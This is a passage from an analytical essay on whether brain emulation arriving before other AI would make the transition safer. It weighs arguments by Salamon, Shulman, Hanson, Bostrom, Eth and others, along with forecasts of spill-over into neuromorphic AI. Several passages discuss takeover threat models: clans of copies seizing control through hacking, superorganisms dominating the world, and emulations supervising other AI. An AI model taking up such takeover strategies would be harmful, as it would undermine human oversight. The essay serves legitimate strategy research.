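Shulman's remedy for changes of character also has a drawback. Hanson argued in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a system built on brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. If copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. This is a problem for the whole argument, because premise 4 relies on emulations doing centuries of original research. Shulman suggested saving new snapshots as copies learn, so that later copies can continue the work. But each snapshot is a slightly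 different person from the one the testers approved, so a long research project would need either constant retesting or a good deal of trust.

Salamon mentioned that moral objections might rule out this kind of testing. If an emulation is conscious, deceiving, confining, restarting or deleting it may be as serious as doing the same to the person it copies. The problem begins before human emulations exist, with emulations of animals. *Can software suffer?* (2014) is a news report on an article in which Sandberg set out the ethical difficulties of emulating human or animal brains for research.

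*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops the point with an imagined case called Emma the Emulation. In the late 2030s, AI systems descended from today's language models cause a series of catastrophes, and governments pause AI development. Researchers later turn to emulation as a more promising kind of AI. A company, OpenMind, has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and has collected brain scans from human volunteers. It expects to get the human version working by trial and error, adjusting the connectome and other settings while running legally required safety tests in a high-security laboratory.

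OpenMind is carefully doing what claim (b) recommends, but if Emma is a person, her developers are altering her mind and locking her up without her agreement. Bradley and Saad conclude that it would be extremely hard to avoid both unsafe AI and the mistreatment of AI that deserves moral consideration. They add that an act can be wrong even if it turns out to harm nobody, because it takes an unjustified moral risk. A developer therefore cannot answer the objection by pointing out that nobody knows whether Emma is conscious. The objection is stronger for emulation than for any other way of building advanced AI, because the close resemblance to a human being that makes an emulation seem trustworthy also strengthens the case that it deserves moral consideration.

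Salamon said that emulation would keep some advantages even without testing of this kind, and those depend mostly on speed.

### Four thousand years in four

Salamon imagined two countries racing to build AI. In such a race, each has a reason to skip safety work to get there sooner. She noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race is four years ahead and reaches emulation first, and if there is enough hardware to run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, then they experience

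4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

before the rival catches up. At a hundred times human speed they would have 400 years. The leader could then afford to be careful, because a century spent on safety would use up only five weeks of its lead at the higher speed.

The result depends almost entirely on how fast the emulations run. The 2026 LessWrong post estimates a maximum of about five times human speed on hardware like today's, which would turn the four years into twenty.

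Computers would also seem slower to fast researchers. At a thousandfold speed, a calculation that takes a day would seem to take almost three years. Salamon's abstract presents this as an advantage, because emulated researchers would have a lot of time to think for each unit of computing. They would have a reason to work out the theory of a safe design before building it, while biological researchers might scale up a method they did not understand. In the talk, she mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months as computers improve. This would not happen to emulations, because they would speed up along with the computers and never see the machines get faster.

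The abstract adds that emulations' speed and numbers would help them supervise less humanlike AI. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would have nearly 17 minutes to think for every second that passes. A large team of copies could check each of the AI's decisions from several angles.

But the extra time can also be used for dangerous research. Suppose it takes 200 years of a team's thinking to build AGI and 1,000 years to build it safely. At a thousandfold speed, the team could build the unsafe version in about ten weeks and the safe version in a year. The leader would have to hold back for more than nine months, during which any faction with access to the same emulations could build the unsafe version. Holding back for nine months is easier than for 800 years, and a government may find it easier to restrain itself than to restrain a rival. Even so, the four thousand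 years are useful only to a leader that already wants to spend them on safety and can keep control of its own researchers and hardware.

Salamon also suggested that emulations might be more careful than people by temperament. They could live indefinitely, so they would have more to lose, and they would already have lived through one radical technological change. That is possible, but a mind with saved backups may have much less to fear from a disaster than a person.

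### Superorganisms and competition

Shulman's 2010 paper gives the most detailed reason to think emulations might become less cautious. He concluded that once there were many emulations, evolution would favor what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims.

The pressure comes from productivity. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. The owner of an emulation can save it in that condition, start a copy from the saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than an hour. The owner can also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the ones that learn best, and copy those for the next round. Both techniques involve deleting enormous numbers of emulations.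 Emulations that care about their own survival would resist this, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

In a free market, copying would continue until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, as Hanson had argued in 1994. Then even a small advantage in productivity would let one group outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer pay for the hardware they ran on. A government could forbid these practices, but Shulman thought that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country with strict rules would quickly fall behind one without them.

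Superorganisms would also fight differently. Shulman described a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, each of whom would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies once it had built new computers, so the losses would be no worse than the deletions of a normal working day.

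Shulman thought the same features could reduce other dangers. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of emulated inspectors to check for forbidden weapons or AI research. Each team would include copies loyal to each side, and an open-source program would protect them from tampering. Their messages would be short and public so that they could not pass on military secrets, and they would regularly return to a saved state, forgetting anything they had seen. Such teams could enforce treaties that human inspectors could not, and on a large enough scale they could produce a single authority able to govern the world. He noted that this authority could protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent dictatorship.

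He therefore concluded that superorganisms raise the risk that one group with bad values takes control of the future but lower the risk that endless competition removes everything people care about. Bostrom had described the second danger in an essay on the future of human evolution, and Salamon mentioned it in her talk: if developers can engineer job skills separately from the rest of a mind, competition may favor workers without the qualities that usually come with those skills, such as humor or the capacity for joy. The premise about inherited values may therefore hold for the first emulations but not for the population that exists after a year of copying, editing and selection.

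In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that Shulman had exaggerated how widely values would be shared. He argued that in both nature and human organizations, values are consistently shared closely within one brain or a small team and much less within a species or a nation. He doubted that a large mind keeps its values in a small separate file that anyone could copy into every part of a system. As the parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He also thought that emulations could get most of the benefits of coordination from property rights, contracts and trade. For example, a copy could agree, before it existed, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its costs.

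Hanson's objection is a good argument against the prediction that a single superorganism would take over the world, since Shulman doesn't estimate the resources needed to keep a large population loyal. But no species, army or company has ever been able to restart copies from a saved state, so the historical pattern may be a poor guide. Hanson's alternative also does little to reassure anyone worried about the loss of human values, because the emulations that flourish are still the ones that accept a short life at subsistence wages. The contracts he describes would speed up their selection. The two writers disagree about whether emulations would end up under one ruler, but both expect the population to change quickly.

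### An unstable starting point

Salamon argued that the present situation is unstable and will eventually give way to one of four lasting outcomes: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, or human extinction. She considered a world with emulations unstable too, because its faster researchers would either build AGI or somehow stop research on it for good. She concluded that passing through emulation probably makes a good final outcome more likely. This holds only if the gains in control outweigh the risk of a second dangerous transition, from emulations to superintelligent AI.

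Emulations might also become superintelligent without anyone designing a new AI. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it, and thought this would make it harder for an emulation to improve itself deliberately. But developers could improve emulations without understanding them, much as evolution improved brains, by making random changes to many copies, testing them, keeping the best performers and repeating the process. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive.

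This procedure directly threatens an emulation's inherited values. The tests measure performance, so a change that makes an emulation cleverer but less kind will survive unless someone also tests for kindness, which is much harder to measure than skill. The people running the experiments would also tend to be those who are not horrified by creating and deleting damaged copies of a human mind. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". The 2026 post similarly argues that small chemical changes already alter personality, and that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention whose effects may be harder to interpret than those of changes to an artificial system.

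Developers could lower the risk by changing emulations slowly, letting each generation study the effects before the next one began. They could also stop when the emulations were only slightly more intelligent than people and ask them to help design a safe AI. Either plan fails if a competitor is willing to go faster. If a plan fails partway, the result might be a superintelligence with some human motives and not others. That could be better than an AI built from scratch with no interest in people, or worse, because its human motives might include cruelty.

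### Hardware and computer security

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg addressed the same question by asking when emulation would be catastrophic and what policy could do about it. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order of the underlying research. They thought emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the first emulations would affect the world more gradually. Hanson had made much the same argument in 1994.

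That conclusion is in tension with Salamon's example of the four-year lead. Her leader gains thousands of years because plenty of fast hardware is already available when emulation arrives. By Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning, this is the dangerous case, since a few people or one group of copies could multiply before anyone else could respond. With little hardware, the transition is gentler, but emulated researchers gain much less time. Supporters of claim (b) therefore cannot count on both benefits in full. Which benefit matters more depends on whether the main danger is rivalry among emulations or the AI they go on to build.

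Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan many brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would make the first emulations more numerous. This may conflict with their preference for an early start, because if neuroscience is the last obstacle, computers will have had more time to improve. In Sandberg's simulation, that situation produced enormous numbers of copies almost at once.

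They connected the risk most strongly to computer security. An emulation needs processor time to run, so if hackers can easily steal processor time, emulations can seize resources from each other by force. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and more likely to destabilize relations between countries if they cannot. Security also matters for Salamon's premises, because a thief could copy a tested and trusted emulation and alter the copy. She had named hacking as one way a clan of copies might take over.

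Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, publishing the technology makes it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing may make it more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned toward the optimistic view and tentatively recommended working toward emulation with open scientific methods and free software. However, anyone who wanted to build neuromorphic AI could also use the neuroscience from open research.

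## The argument that pushing emulation would bring unsafe AI sooner

To emulate a brain, a laboratory has to learn how neurons respond to signals and how synapses change, and it will learn much of this years before it can emulate anyone. Other developers could use the same findings to build neuromorphic AI, which doesn't require scanning a particular person and doesn't inherit anyone's character. Many people accepted claim (b), that the world would be safer if emulation came first. Because of this spill-over and a worry about timing, they still rejected claim (c), that anyone should try to make it come first.

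### The 2011 workshop

A few months after Salamon's talk, the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit and later published a short report on the discussion. Participants estimated the chance of a "win", a future that goes well for humanity, depending on which technology arrived first. They put it at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, counting both AI designed to be safe and AI that was not. They also judged that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation.

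The participants treated timing as the most important tiebreaker in deciding whether to speed up emulation. They thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, leaving people less time to learn how to make them safe and making a good outcome less likely. Their best guess was that humanity should not speed up the technology. Their need for a tiebreaker suggests that the other considerations were nearly balanced.

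The estimates are weak evidence about what would happen. The Singularity Institute convened the group, nobody had a track record in forecasting superintelligence, and the organizers listed many shortcomings in how they had collected people's opinions. The figures are more useful as a record of what informed people in this circle believed in 2011. They were very pessimistic about de novo AI and still advised against pushing emulation, the main alternative.

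One reader of the report challenged its claim about neuromorphic AI. He wrote that scientists would have good models of single neurons before they had a whole emulation, but that going from neurons to a thinking machine might be about as hard as going from transistors to one. Another contributor replied that evolution had already shaped neurons, unlike transistors, to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to assemble them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so engineers could simulate those parts early. The reply shows that partial results provide useful information, but not how much. Hanson, who thought that understanding part of a brain yields little, would have sided with the reader.

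### When a push would help

The workshop's reasoning can be put as a small calculation. Suppose that without a push de novo AI arrives first. With a push, emulation arrives first with probability q, and otherwise neuromorphic AI does. Let w_E, w_N and w_D be the chances of a good outcome if the first arrival is emulation, neuromorphic AI or de novo AI. The push helps only if

q·w_E + (1 − q)·w_N > w_D,

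which is the same as

w_E > [w_D − (1 − q)·w_N] / q.

The workshop supplies w_D = 0.14. The other inputs here are invented for illustration. If q = 0.15, in line with the group's view that neuromorphic AI would probably win the race, and if w_N = 0.10, then w_E has to exceed (0.14 − 0.085) / 0.15, or about 0.37. Emulation would have to be more than two and a half times as promising as de novo AI before a push was worth making. Other invented values give very different thresholds:

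| Chance that a push yields emulation first (q) | Chance of a good outcome with neuromorphic AI first (w_N) | Emulation's chance (w_E) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

If neuromorphic AI is exactly as safe as de novo AI, as in the first row, spill-over does no harm and any advantage for emulation is enough. The objection therefore depends on the belief that a brain-like machine without a person's values is more dangerous than one engineers designed from scratch. It also depends on q, since at even odds emulation needs only a modest advantage.

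The push might also bring the first arrival forward. If the lost years of preparation lower the chance of success on both routes by two percentage points, the inputs that gave a threshold of 0.37 now give 0.50. Each extra point off the chance of success raises the threshold by nearly seven points, because the loss is certain but the benefit comes only 15% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a push removes any chance of de novo AI arriving first, which is unrealistic. More generally, a push transfers some probability from de novo AI to emulation (call it a) and some to neuromorphic AI (call it b). The net gain is

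a·(w_E − w_D) − b·(w_D − w_N).

With the same invented values, a push that moves one percentage point to emulation and six to neuromorphic AI is worthwhile only if w_E exceeds 0.38, almost the same threshold as before. But the push matters far less, since de novo AI still arrives first in nearly every case. Someone who expects de novo AI soon regardless should think that a push does little good or harm.

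### Whether emulation changes the race

On LessWrong, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote there often, asked whether the workshop's argument about timing would not also rule out speeding up de novo AI. The institute answered that it would, in line with differential technological development, the idea of choosing which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Dai pointed out that the institute nonetheless favored work on some topics within de novo AI, such as decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. By the same logic, some topics within emulation might deserve support because they contributed little to neuromorphic AI. He guessed that emulation offered more of these than research on Friendly AI, the institute's name for AI that reliably serves human interests, though he said he knew much less about emulation.

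Dai had acted on this reasoning. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought it helped people building unsafe AI as much as anyone else. He was willing to resume such work once emulation or some other way of raising human intelligence had arrived, or if it became clear that de novo AI was much easier than either.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, doubted that emulation would improve the odds. He argued that safe AI is in a race with unsafe AI at every stage, and that emulation would give much more time to all emulated researchers, whether or not they worked on safety. He accepted that a safety group that controlled most of the world's emulations could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years for biological researchers before disaster struck. But he saw no reason to think that such a group would get control,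 and thought this no more likely than solving the problem beforehand.

Dai answered that the later race would be fairer. He thought safe AI was much harder to build than unsafe AI, so a safety group of ordinary researchers would need a huge advantage in talent and money. After emulation, it might need only a slightly larger share of the emulations than everyone else had. And any group that dominated emulation, even one with no special interest in safety, would have little to gain from building AGI at once, because it would already be ahead and could take time to think. Nesov replied that only "natural stupidity" would make such a group hurry. He saw this as a reason to develop enough safety theory in advance to make a deliberate delay look respectable.

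Dai's point about the leader is persuasive only if the lead is secure. A government that leads in emulation but fears losing that lead soon has a reason to use its advantage quickly, and building AGI would be the obvious use. Nesov gave no reason to expect safety groups to do equally badly before and after emulation. Whoever chose the first people to upload would have some influence over which side had more researchers.

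Both men thought the workshop's 14% was too high. If they are right, the bar is lower in absolute terms. For example, if w_D is only 0.05 and w_N is 0.04 (both invented figures), a push with q = 0.15 helps once emulation's chance exceeds about 0.11. Extreme pessimism about de novo AI is one of the better reasons to gamble on emulation, but only for someone who thinks the gamble would go better than the default. Dai thought it would, while Nesov was pessimistic about both.

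### Bostrom on coupling and the second transition

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought emulation was coupled with neuromorphic AI, meaning that work on one tends to produce the other. A project to build emulations may therefore produce neuromorphic AI, which he considered probably bad. In the guide's summary, he also argued that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, because it brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers use brute force where they would otherwise need to understand what they are building. Emulation needs enormous computing power, so a push that included better hardware would add to this problem.

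He then asked whether emulation would be safer even if the push succeeded, and he doubted each of the usual benefits. He shared the worry about altered emulations and noted that engineers can design an AI to be understandable. He also thought that a model might be accurate enough to do a job but not to keep the original person's values, and that human values might be a poor template anyway. The transition to emulations might be slower and easier to control, but a slow transition makes it more likely that many competing powers emerge, which Bostrom also counted as a danger.

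The guide disputes the claim about speed, since emulation might arrive abruptly, as it does in Sandberg's simulation when neuroscience is the last obstacle.

Bostrom's most distinctive objection concerns what he called the second transition, from emulation to superintelligent AI. The human brain's design limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so de novo AI can ultimately become more powerful. If emulation comes first, humanity will probably go through two dangerous periods, one when emulations appear and another when they or their employers build something smarter. If superintelligent AI comes first and turns out well, it can manage the later arrival of emulation, and humanity faces only one.

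Two transitions are not necessarily riskier than one, because the first might make the second much safer. Bostrom gave several reasons for this. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have a smaller advantage over the minds around it. Those minds would also be closer to it in ability, which probably makes controlling it easier. If developers had improved the emulations, people more intelligent than anyone now alive would manage the second transition. And the group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without close rivals. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

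In the earlier formula, w_E is the chance of getting through both the arrival of emulations and the later arrival of AI. Suppose the world has a 90% chance of surviving the first, another invented figure. For w_E to reach 37%, the chance that later AI then goes well must be about 41%, nearly three times the workshop's 14% for biological humans. Whether emulated researchers could raise the chance that much depends mainly on how much faster they would think and whether the careful ones would be in charge.

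According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom listed conditions under which promoting emulation makes more sense:

- Someone doubts that biological humans will learn to control AI.
- They worry less than he did about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and competition among many powers.
- They expect emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time.
- They want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

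If emulation and de novo AI would arrive at similar dates, extra effort has a real chance of changing which comes first. But emulated researchers would then have only a short time before de novo AI would have arrived anyway, which is long enough only if they think very fast. The case for promoting emulation therefore depends on both close dates and very fast emulations.

Another disagreement is about values. The workshop treated an earlier arrival as a disadvantage, which is natural for someone whose main concern is the long-run future of humanity. Bostrom noted that people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to want speed, since most people alive today will otherwise die before advanced technology could save them. For people with this view, the workshop's tiebreaker may favor the opposite choice. The guide adds that they should become more cautious once society has a reasonable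 chance of greatly extending life by less dangerous means, because they would then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

### Eth's condition

Eth accepted Bostrom's ranking of neuromorphic AI as the worst of the three routes. He imagined plotting the expected safety of an AI against its similarity to a human brain. The line first slopes down, because more brainlike designs are messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It rises steeply only when the copy is nearly complete and includes compassion and other human values, so the curve is J-shaped. On this view, an emulation project that stalls or leaks leaves the world with AI that is brainlike enough to be hard to align but not complete enough to have human values.

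He disagreed with Bostrom about the second transition, which he thought would be much riskier than the first. He therefore thought the main question about emulation was how it would affect that transition. He would want able and ethical uploads working on safe AI, and he thought that if a team of them failed, biological researchers would be even less likely to succeed. He also argued that emulations could help with alignment methods in which AI learns human values by observing people and receiving feedback on its behavior. Biological people can give only so much feedback in a year, but emulations running a thousand times faster could give far more.

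Eth conceded that the economy in Hanson's *The Age of Em* might undermine this, because companies would select emulations for profit and might treat safety as a luxury. Hanson also gives some reason to expect emulated workers to be more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than most people today, which would help. Nesov's objection applies too, because a reckless firm could have equally patient and careful workers work on unsafe AI.

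Eth's support for claim (c) is conditional. He favored speeding up emulation only if doing so makes emulation more likely to come first, makes de novo AI less likely to do so, and does not raise the chance of neuromorphic AI. This condition makes b zero or negative in the general formula, so a push is worthwhile whenever emulation is safer than de novo AI. In practice, it is hard to find research that satisfies the condition.

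He proposed nanoscale neural probes, which could record inside a living brain at a resolution finer than a single cell. He argued that neuromorphic AI mainly needs a conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs a great deal of detail. Much of the brain's information processing happens at scales smaller than a cell, and he thought dead, sliced tissue was unlikely to reveal enough of it. Probes would therefore be nearly necessary for emulation but merely useful for neuromorphic AI.

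But Eth also listed the probes among the technologies that would greatly help neuroscience in general, including the study of neural circuits. If neuromorphic AI lacks only a theory of how the brain learns, then recording thousands of synapses as they change may be the fastest way to find one. Emulation also needs scanning, modeling and computing, so a breakthrough in probes could make neuromorphic AI possible while emulation still needed years of work, even if probes are necessary for emulation and only helpful for neuromorphic AI.

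### Understanding the brain on the way to copying it

Emulation's supporters claimed that it could succeed without anyone understanding how the brain produces thought, and they treated this as its main attraction. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI built on the brain's principles safe, disputes the claim and thinks researchers are much more likely to understand the brain first.

Byrnes separated two things that people mean by "reverse engineering the brain". One is working out the algorithms that the brain runs and writing a program that uses similar ones, which would be brain-inspired AI. The other is reproducing one particular brain in full, which would be emulation. He argued that emulation can come first only if nobody works out the algorithms in the meantime. In a discussion on LessWrong, he guessed that emulation might be about a hundred years away, though he admitted that nobody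 knows. He ruled out an AI built on the brain's algorithms within five years but not within 20 or 30.

His reason is that such a program would not need much of the brain's size and complexity. An adult brain contains a lifetime of learning, which the program could acquire from experience, and much biological machinery that a computer does not need. An emulation has to reproduce all of it, including the details that nobody understands.

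Emulation also depends on functionalization, and the most important rules to find are those by which synapses strengthen and weaken. A model without them could hold a conversation for a while but could not form a lasting memory. With them, a developer might train a large network on data without scanning a brain. If so, the project would give other developers something close to the brain's learning method before it emulated anyone.

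This last step has a gap, because a rule for how one synapse changes does not explain how billions of them produce intelligence. Someone can likewise know how a transistor works without being able to design a processor. Researchers might copy both the local rules and the wiring without understanding why the whole works. They would probably not stay ignorant for long, though. Once they could run part of a brain on a computer, they could switch off any piece of it, change any setting and repeat the experiment as often as they liked, none of which is possible with living tissue. Understanding would then advance much faster than it does now, perhaps well before anyone had a complete human emulation.

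Byrnes thought it very unlikely that even advocacy and dedicated funding could make emulation come first, so he had not thought hard about whether that would be good. His skepticism of claim (c) is therefore mainly about feasibility. He has also argued that mapping connectomes is good for AI safety, which is compatible with his skepticism because a wiring map does not by itself reveal how synapses learn.

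### The case that emulation research does net harm

A recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the spill-over argument more general. The writer thinks a successful human emulation would be extremely valuable because it would amount to a mostly aligned AGI that could help end the danger from other AI. Given how large that danger is, the writer would accept the considerable risks of giving an uploaded person so much power. The writer objects only to partial progress, arguing that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad, solving nearly all of it would be very good, and a typical research program is much more likely to end up with a partial solution.

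The essay calls the intermediate results partial brain emulations, meaning anything that reproduces some of the features that make human brains powerful. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for building one. The essay argues that partial results are inevitable because some features of the brain are much easier to capture than others, so research will solve the easy ones long before the hard ones. Some regions are easier to reach, some cell types are better understood, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. AI companies would be the best placed to exploit whatever comes out first, because their business is turning ideas about intelligence into products.

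The essay then considers several ways around the problem. One is to copy the brain without trying to understand it, as the original theory of emulation recommends. The writer replies that any practical project would have to test partial models and use shortcuts, and that a tool able to copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex much earlier. Another is for a single project to keep its discoveries secret until it finishes. But the work would take many years and a large staff, and even the news that some method works would help outsiders.

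Researchers could also model only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out learning, so that others could not obtain the brain's learning rules. Such a model might be accurate for a second or for half a minute, but not for ten minutes or ten days. The writer compares its usefulness to that of existing language models. This reply is strong against anyone hoping to use emulations as researchers, since research depends on learning. It applies less to using a frozen model to study how people make decisions.

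The most interesting of these exchanges concerns machine learning. Researchers could measure whatever parts of the brain they can and train a network to fill in the rest, so that the model behaves as it should. The essay warns that such training will usually find something that works before it finds what human brains actually do. The resulting model might match a person for 30 seconds and then drift because it learns in an inhuman way. The more a project relies on such training, the weaker its claim to have copied a trustworthy human, and the more it resembles ordinary AI development informed by unusually good neuroscience.

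The medical evidence on brain injuries and drugs also supports the essay's claim that abilities can survive the loss of humane motives. The argument depends on this claim, because if a brain model became useful only once it was fully human, there would be few dangerous intermediate stages. The claim that research will stall partway is less secure. It follows from the difficulty of emulation, but a project that stalls very early may produce nothing that AI companies want.

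The writer allows for exceptions. Mapping the brain's wiring might be harmless or even helpful, though the writer is only slightly confident of this. AI companies might find partial emulations much harder to use than the writer supposes. Another group might also discover the brain's main algorithms first, leaving an emulation project with few secrets to leak. The writer points to Flourish, a company reportedly funded with $500 million, where a neuroscientist has described the goal as finding the brain's "core algorithm". The writer says these opinions are recent and do not come from expertise in neuroscience.

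### How much neuroscience has helped AI

The obvious reply is that AI has advanced enormously without much help from detailed neuroscience. The idea of a neural network came from biology, and convolutional networks borrowed a little from studies of vision, though real neurons do not share one detector as the units in those networks do. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts its predictions by comparing each one with the next, from behavioral psychology and a branch of mathematics called dynamic programming. The algorithm is sometimes credited to neuroscience, but Wolfram Schultz's work showing that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way came nearly a decade later, so it confirmed the algorithm and did not inspire it. Much of the progress since has come from better training methods, larger datasets and more computing power, none of which came from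 the study of synapses.

The author of a 2026 memo on emulation turned this history into a number. He estimated that spending $100 million on emulation before the arrival of AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies two fractions. One is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, which he put at 3%. The other is the share of relevant neuroscience that the $100 million would buy, which he put at 7%, assuming that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the kinds of neuroscience that might matter to AI:

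0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days.

The result doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is 20 years away instead of 10, the same money makes up half as large a share of the neuroscience done before then, but there is twice as much AI progress to influence. The memo's low case, with fractions of 1% and 5%, gives 0.2 days, and its high case, with 10% for both, gives about four days.

The author based his 3% estimate on past advances and on spending. By his count, neuroscience deserves credit for at most 20% of the major advances in deep learning over the field's whole history, around 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and only a few billion on relevant neuroscience, so if neuroscience were contributing much more than its share of the money, AI companies would be badly misjudging where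 to invest. He thought the most likely figure was zero and used 3% to allow for surprises.

He also considered a sudden breakthrough. If today's methods stop improving, and each decade there is a 20% chance that neuroscience supplies the missing idea and saves five years, the expected saving is one year per decade, or 10%. He used this figure as his high case and thought it was generous.

These figures are rough, and the author worked them out with help from the language model Claude. The memo also gives inconsistent figures for world spending on relevant neuroscience, with $0.5 billion a year for all basic neuroscience in one place and $2 billion to $4 billion for just the part relevant to computation in another. Using those values instead of the author's puts the central estimate between a quarter of a day and a little over two days, so the inconsistency hardly affects the conclusion.

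A more serious problem is the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar spent on neuroscience. Byrnes's reasoning and the essay on net harm both imply that it helps much more, because emulation projects look for the brain's learning rules and most neuroscientists do not. The memo itself notes that almost nobody is working seriously on those rules. If emulation money is ten times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience money, the central estimate becomes about eight days. If it is a hundred times as useful, the central estimate becomes eleven weeks and the high case becomes a year.

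Past experience can't show which multiplier is right. The forum essay attributes the lack of spill-over so far to neuroscience not having advanced far enough to produce much worth borrowing. If that plausible explanation is right, emulation research has made too little progress over the past 15 years to test the claim. But it also means the danger depends on a kind of success that no laboratory is close to. A $100 million grant made today is unlikely to do much harm through spill-over, and about as unlikely to change which technology comes first.

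Claim (c) requires a much larger program than the one-day estimate covers, because bringing human emulation forward by decades would cost billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would speed up AI by about eleven weeks. But the speedup could be larger, since a program of that size would be far bigger than the rest of the field and, if it worked, would uncover far more about learning than neuroscience has so far. The risk would also be greatest when emulation had its best chance. If AI progress stalled for decades, emulation would have time to catch up, and AI developers stuck for new ideas would have a strong reason to search its findings for the one they were missing.

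## How far brain emulation and AI have each come

The first milestone in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap was to emulate a simple animal such as the roundworm. Eighteen years later, nobody has done so. AI has meanwhile advanced faster than almost anyone in the emulation debate predicted. Progress in the two fields can't be measured on the same scale, but progress in each is evidence about which technology will arrive first.

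### The roundworm

The 1986 map of the roughly 300 neurons in *C. elegans*, a millimeter-long worm, took 15 years to make, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Computing power was never the obstacle to emulating the worm. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. If emulation needed only a wiring map and a fast enough computer, someone could have emulated the worm almost forty years ago.

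Several groups have tried to simulate the worm C. elegans. A 2005 project called Virtual C. elegans simulated how the worm controls its movements, but nobody had measured many of the quantities it needed, so its makers estimated them with machine learning. In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman reviewed such attempts as a test of how close emulation was. The same year, volunteers and scientists launched OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole animal. A 2021 LessWrong post revisited Kaufman's question and reported no progress in ten years.

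That was a fair description of the working models, but the measurements had improved. Biologists had remapped the worm's wiring in both sexes and at several ages, and by 2021 they could give its neurons distinctive colors, so that experimenters could tell which neuron they were watching.

The main obstacle was functionalization, or working out how each cell responds to its inputs, which a wiring map doesn't show. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm's modelers had electrical recordings for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels and had to infer the rest from other species.

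Some signals don't follow the wiring. Worm neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on cells with no synapse to the neuron that released them. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head while imaging the others, measuring how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted, because many of them bypassed the synapses.

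Experiments of this kind could eventually supply what the map lacks, but worms bend and coil as they crawl, which makes it hard for software to keep track of their neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the larger datasets, for which experimenters imaged about 60 crawling worms for 16 minutes each. They captured about 150 head neurons, half the nervous system, at fewer than two images a second. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

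BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation, is the most advanced worm model so far. It joins a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some basic sensory responses. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that it does not copy any particular worm and that it cannot learn, because the strengths of its connections are fixed. Real worms learn to approach smells they associate with food and avoid those they associate with harm. BAAIWorm lacks the rules for how synapses change, which are the hardest part of functionalization.

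Simeon and colleagues tried a different method in 2024. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of activity. The networks do not control a body. They learn the patterns without reproducing the mechanism, so they are simulations rather than emulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

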